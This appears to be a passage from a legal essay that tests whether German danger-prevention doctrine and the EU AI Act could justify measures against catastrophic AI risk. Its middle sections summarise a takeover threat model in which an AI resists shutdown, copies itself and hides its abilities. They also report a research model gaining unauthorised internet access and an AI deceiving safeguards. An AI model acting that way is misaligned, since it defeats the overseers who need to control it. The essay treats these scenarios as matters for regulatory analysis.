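No court has combined these rulings into a single test, but they can be read as one. If facts, experience or statistics support a forecast of harm, the police may act under their general powers. The required probability falls as the harm becomes graver and rises as the measure becomes more intrusive, but some probability is always required. If experts can give a coherent account of a possible harm but cannot say whether it is sufficiently probable, parliament decides whether to require precautions by statute.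 In environmental matters, parliament must take account of reliable indications of grave or irreversible harm. Even parliament may not authorise the most intrusive measures without a specific danger. If there is neither a coherent causal account nor any evidence from experience, nobody is obliged to act, however great the imagined harm.

If a hypothetical chemical works beside a town has storage tanks of a type that has exploded several times elsewhere, the authority can order the owner to empty them, even though an explosion in any given month is unlikely. The authority needs a statute on precaution if it instead wants to restrict a new compound used at the works because toxicologists see a plausible way for it to harm unborn children but have no data on how often it would. If a neighbour predicts that the compound will poison the whole country but cannot explain how, predicting that it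 will poison the whole continent does not strengthen the case for restricting it.

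## Applying the rule to catastrophic AI risk

No court or legal scholar appears to have explicitly applied the Je-desto-Formel or the Kalkar decision to catastrophic AI risk. Applying them to AI is therefore an analogy, which a German court might reject.

The most relevant German text weighs against applying the formula to AI. In *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel discuss the AI law that the European Commission proposed in 2021. They treat AI as a matter for precaution (Vorsorge) rather than for averting danger. Safety engineers can calculate how often a hazard will arise if they know how a system is built and how often its parts fail. With AI, they argue, people mostly suspect and fear harms rather than know them from solid evidence, so precaution also means more research. They are concerned with uses such as hiring and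 medicine, not extinction. Another German paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, comes closer to the formula's logic in holding that even a low probability of very great harm matters for what people should do. But it makes this point about mass unemployment, and as a principle of risk analysis, not of law.

Two legal arguments address AI catastrophe on grounds other than the Je-desto-Formel. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It relies on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. It concedes that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. The Je-desto-Formel always requires some probability, whereas the precautionary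 principle is meant for cases in which nobody can state one. The principle's weakness is its uncertain legal status. Some scholars confine it to environmental law, and a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers still disputed whether it was a general principle.

*In Dubio Pro Futura* (Christoph Bublitz and Christoph Winter, Verfassungsblog, 2022) proposes a tie-breaking rule for courts. If several answers remain equally acceptable after all other legal rules have been applied, judges should choose the one that best serves humanity's long-term interests, which include avoiding catastrophe from unaligned AI. Because the rule only breaks ties, it cannot establish that a danger exists. It could matter for whether "practically excluded" becomes a stricter standard as the possible harm grows, which Kalkar left open.

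### The threshold at eight billion deaths

The first step of the police-law test is easy, because human life ranks among the highest protected interests and extinction would destroy all the others too. The forecast is the first difficult step.

If *S* is eight billion deaths and *k* stays at 0.5, the threshold *k*/*S* is about 6 in 100 billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is sixteen times that. Nobody can tell whether an unprecedented event has a probability of one in a billion or one in a trillion, so almost any story about AI ending the world would qualify as a danger. So would a story in which banning AI ends the world, for example by preventing the discovery of a cure for a pandemic.

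The result also depends heavily on the shape of the formula. Dividing *k* by the square root of *S*, rather than by *S* itself, raises the threshold for eight billion deaths about 90,000-fold, to about one in 180,000. For 1,000 deaths, it raises the threshold only about thirtyfold.

German courts avoid this problem by requiring a factual basis before they weigh probability against harm, as they did in the 2006 profiling case and the CERN case. Most scenarios in which AI ends the world would not meet that requirement.

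Druzin and colleagues summarise the usual account of AI catastrophe, which starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what people want. A powerful system may pursue a goal its developers did not intend, and it then has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once off. If it is capable enough, it might copy itself to other computers or hide its abilities. People might also have built it so deeply into power grids and finance that shutting it down would itself be ruinous.

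This account would probably meet the minimum standards of the CERN decision. Researchers have published and debated its steps for years, including a formal analysis of when a machine would let people switch it off. Its proponents also address objections, such as the possibility that gains in machine intelligence will slow down and stop. The last step, from losing control of a system to mass death, is the least developed. The best-known illustration, a machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips, is a thought experiment and doesn't show that such a machine is likely.

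### The evidence from 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

If this estimate counted as the *p* in the formula, it would be more than a billion times the threshold for eight billion deaths, and it would easily exceed the threshold in the square-root version too. German authorities must take expert knowledge into account, and someone who works on the most advanced systems has plenty of it. But a personal estimate is a degree of belief, and another expert with the same information might arrive at 0.1%. A court would therefore ask for the facts and reasons behind the estimate, as the judges in the profiling case would have.

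If current models pose little risk, as Hubinger believes, ordering a company to withdraw one would do little to avert the catastrophe. The risk lies mainly in systems nobody has built yet, and controlling how companies build them is a task for legislation, not for a police order.

OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence in one respect, because it followed an actual incident. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. The incident supports one step in the causal account, that a leading developer's barriers can fail. It does not establish that the model had a harmful aim or could have done anything catastrophic online. Estimating a failure rate would also require knowing how many comparable runs had no such incident.

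An authority with jurisdiction over the computers could reasonably have treated the incident as a suspicion of danger (Gefahrenverdacht). On the majority view in German law, the authority could then have investigated and ordered a provisional safeguard, such as disconnecting the model. OpenAI has since taken a similar step by running its frontier training without live internet access.

The threshold for legislation is lower. Under the CERN decision, it is enough that scientists discuss an intelligible way for the catastrophe to occur. A published causal account, a warning from a senior researcher and an actual containment failure together come close to that standard, and arguably meet it. The same evidence would hardly let the police act against a model already on sale, because it does not connect a particular model with a sufficiently probable catastrophe.

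### Missing frequencies and divided experts

Reactor engineers could calculate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) finds that AI has little data from past incidents and that the reasons systems fail are poorly understood. Information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. The paper recommends collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. That would help, but an AI system that can deceive one safeguard might deceive the next in the same way. Multiplying separate failure rates would then understate the risk, as it does for a reactor when an earthquake can disable several safety systems at once.

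*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes how the probability assigned to a harm depends on the concept of probability used. Someone who counts only observed events may assign a probability of zero to a harm that has never occurred, which rewards a company for collecting little data. Someone who starts from a prior belief and updates it will get a probability above zero, and a cautious regulator may use the upper end of the plausible range. The probability also depends on how the event is defined. If each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a certain harm, a billion independent conversations have about a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

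Missing data can prevent a finding of danger, but a statute can still require precaution, as the Atomic Energy Act did in the Wyhl case.

Expert disagreement has a similar effect. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The Chamber of Progress objected that a Californian AI safety bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction". In Germany, ITAS's technology-assessment project *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* lists a 2025 talk on the tacit assumptions and rhetoric behind claims of existential risk. The split is wider than in the CERN case and looks more like the dispute over dangerous dogs, which the Federal Administrative Court left to the legislature.

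### The costs of restriction and the choice of measure

Among critics who write about AI specifically, Druzin and colleagues name John McGinnis, who calls regulating against AI's existential threat a folly, and Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, who argue that precaution undermines progress in AI. They also cite Cass Sunstein, who argues more generally that the precautionary principle threatens to paralyse decision-makers, because regulation, inaction and everything in between can all carry a risk of harm.

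Sunstein's objection also applies to the Je-desto-Formel once the harms are large enough. Restricting AI could delay medical discoveries or leave the most advanced systems to less careful developers, and the formula has no term for either loss. The factual requirement rules out the weakest claims about such harms, since a prediction that a ban would doom humanity needs as coherent an account as a prediction that AI will. But if there is good evidence that both AI and restricting it could cause serious harm, the formula counts both as dangers and cannot rank them, so someone has to compare the options, including their benefits.

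The formula also does not identify the right measure. A finding of danger might support anything from compulsory safety tests to a ban on training larger models, and proportionality only partly narrows the choice. A measure must first be suitable. A German ban on training frontier models would do little to reduce the risk of extinction if companies kept training them in the United States and China, although it might still be useful as part of an international agreement. The measure must also be necessary, so a ban fails if a milder measure would work equally well, which is often unclear with AI.

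Under the 2006 decision, the required probability also rises with the intrusiveness of the measure. Reporting duties and outside testing are easier to justify on uncertain facts than a general halt to development, because they restrict companies only moderately and produce the missing evidence. Testing may come too late if the first serious failure causes extinction. That is a strong argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but it applies equally to every alleged route to extinction, including invented ones, so it cannot replace evidence.

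### Numerical limits

Legislators could set the numerical threshold that the courts have avoided setting. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they are only a rough proxy for it, because risk also depends on who has access to the model and how well society can defend itself.

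Other industries already have numerical limits. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death for a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many regulators require operators to reduce risks between two such limits until the cost of further reduction becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This middle range resembles the grey area between danger and residual risk, where Marburger says cost may already count.

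There are good arguments for such limits. A company that fixes a limit in advance cannot wait to see a risk estimate before deciding what is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets regulators treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find better safeguards. The Kalkar judges similarly preferred a moving standard to fixed technical values.

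Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that current risk estimates are unreliable. Companies facing a strict limit may also be tempted to produce low estimates, and a general-purpose technology has more uses than anyone can foresee. Setting a threshold requires judgements about the value of a life and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds. A regulator would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then trace the ways a model could cause the harm, and then identify the capabilities at which the risk would exceed that level without further safeguards.

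There is also no agreed rule for how far the acceptable probability should fall as the harm grows. In their figures, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges across industries and countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. Even the most lenient of these limits, if lowered in proportion to the number of deaths, would be about one in eight trillion per year for eight billion deaths. No existing method could verify that an AI system meets that limit. A usable rule would need a minimum probability below which the limit does not fall, as Kalkar's "practical reason" implies for reactors. Choosing that minimum is a political decision, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such thresholds.

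### Who could act under the AI Act

For AI, the relevant legislature is mostly the European Union's. Its AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but does not explain how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act follows a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators first ask how grave an interference with rights would be and then consider its probability. They warn that multiplying the two can make an extremely severe but improbable harm look minor. That is true when the severity scale is short, such as a rating from one to five, but when severity means the number of deaths, extinction outweighs almost everything else even if it is improbable.

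Changes to the Act's lists of regulated uses require evidence. According to the European Commission's review of these lists, *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a further use can be classified as high-risk only if its risk is demonstrable and comparable to those of the uses already on the list. Novelty or public concern is not enough. Prohibiting a practice outright takes new legislation, such as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. If a system is not intended for that purpose, the ban applies only where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and adequate safeguards are missing. A similar ban for catastrophic risk would need to rest on warning signs, because testers cannot reproduce an extinction.

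The Act's rules on general-purpose models are more relevant to catastrophe. The Act classifies models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations as posing systemic risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Measures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. This is the closest the Act comes to the Je-desto-Formel. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly address the risk of extinction, although recital 110 lists problems of human control among the risks that deserve attention.

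The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under Article 93 of the 2024 Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request that a provider reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard resembles the substantiated warning in the CERN case more than the sufficient probability of police law. The Commission can therefore act on evidence that would give a German police authority only a suspicion.

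According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers providers in any country, but only if they place models on the EU market or offer AI systems there. This limit matters for the OpenAI incident because a model that a company outside the EU trains and uses only for its own research may fall outside the Act, even though an uncontrolled system could cause harm before anyone sells it.

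German authorities have a smaller role. The Act applies directly, and each member state had to name authorities to carry it out, according to the government's bill in the Deutscher Bundestag. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, has been Germany's market surveillance authority for AI since 29 July 2026 and also receives complaints. The 2026 amendments, which took effect two days earlier, reduced what national regulators supervise. The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office oversight* (2026). National authorities remain responsible in certain exceptions, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

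The German parliament cannot simply fill the gaps with its own precautionary statute. According to the first recital of the 2024 Act, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. Police law probably still applies to a specific danger in Germany. If an AI agent running in a Frankfurt data centre were disabling hospital computers, the police could order the operator to disconnect it. They would not need the Je-desto-Formel to justify the order, because the harm would already be under way.
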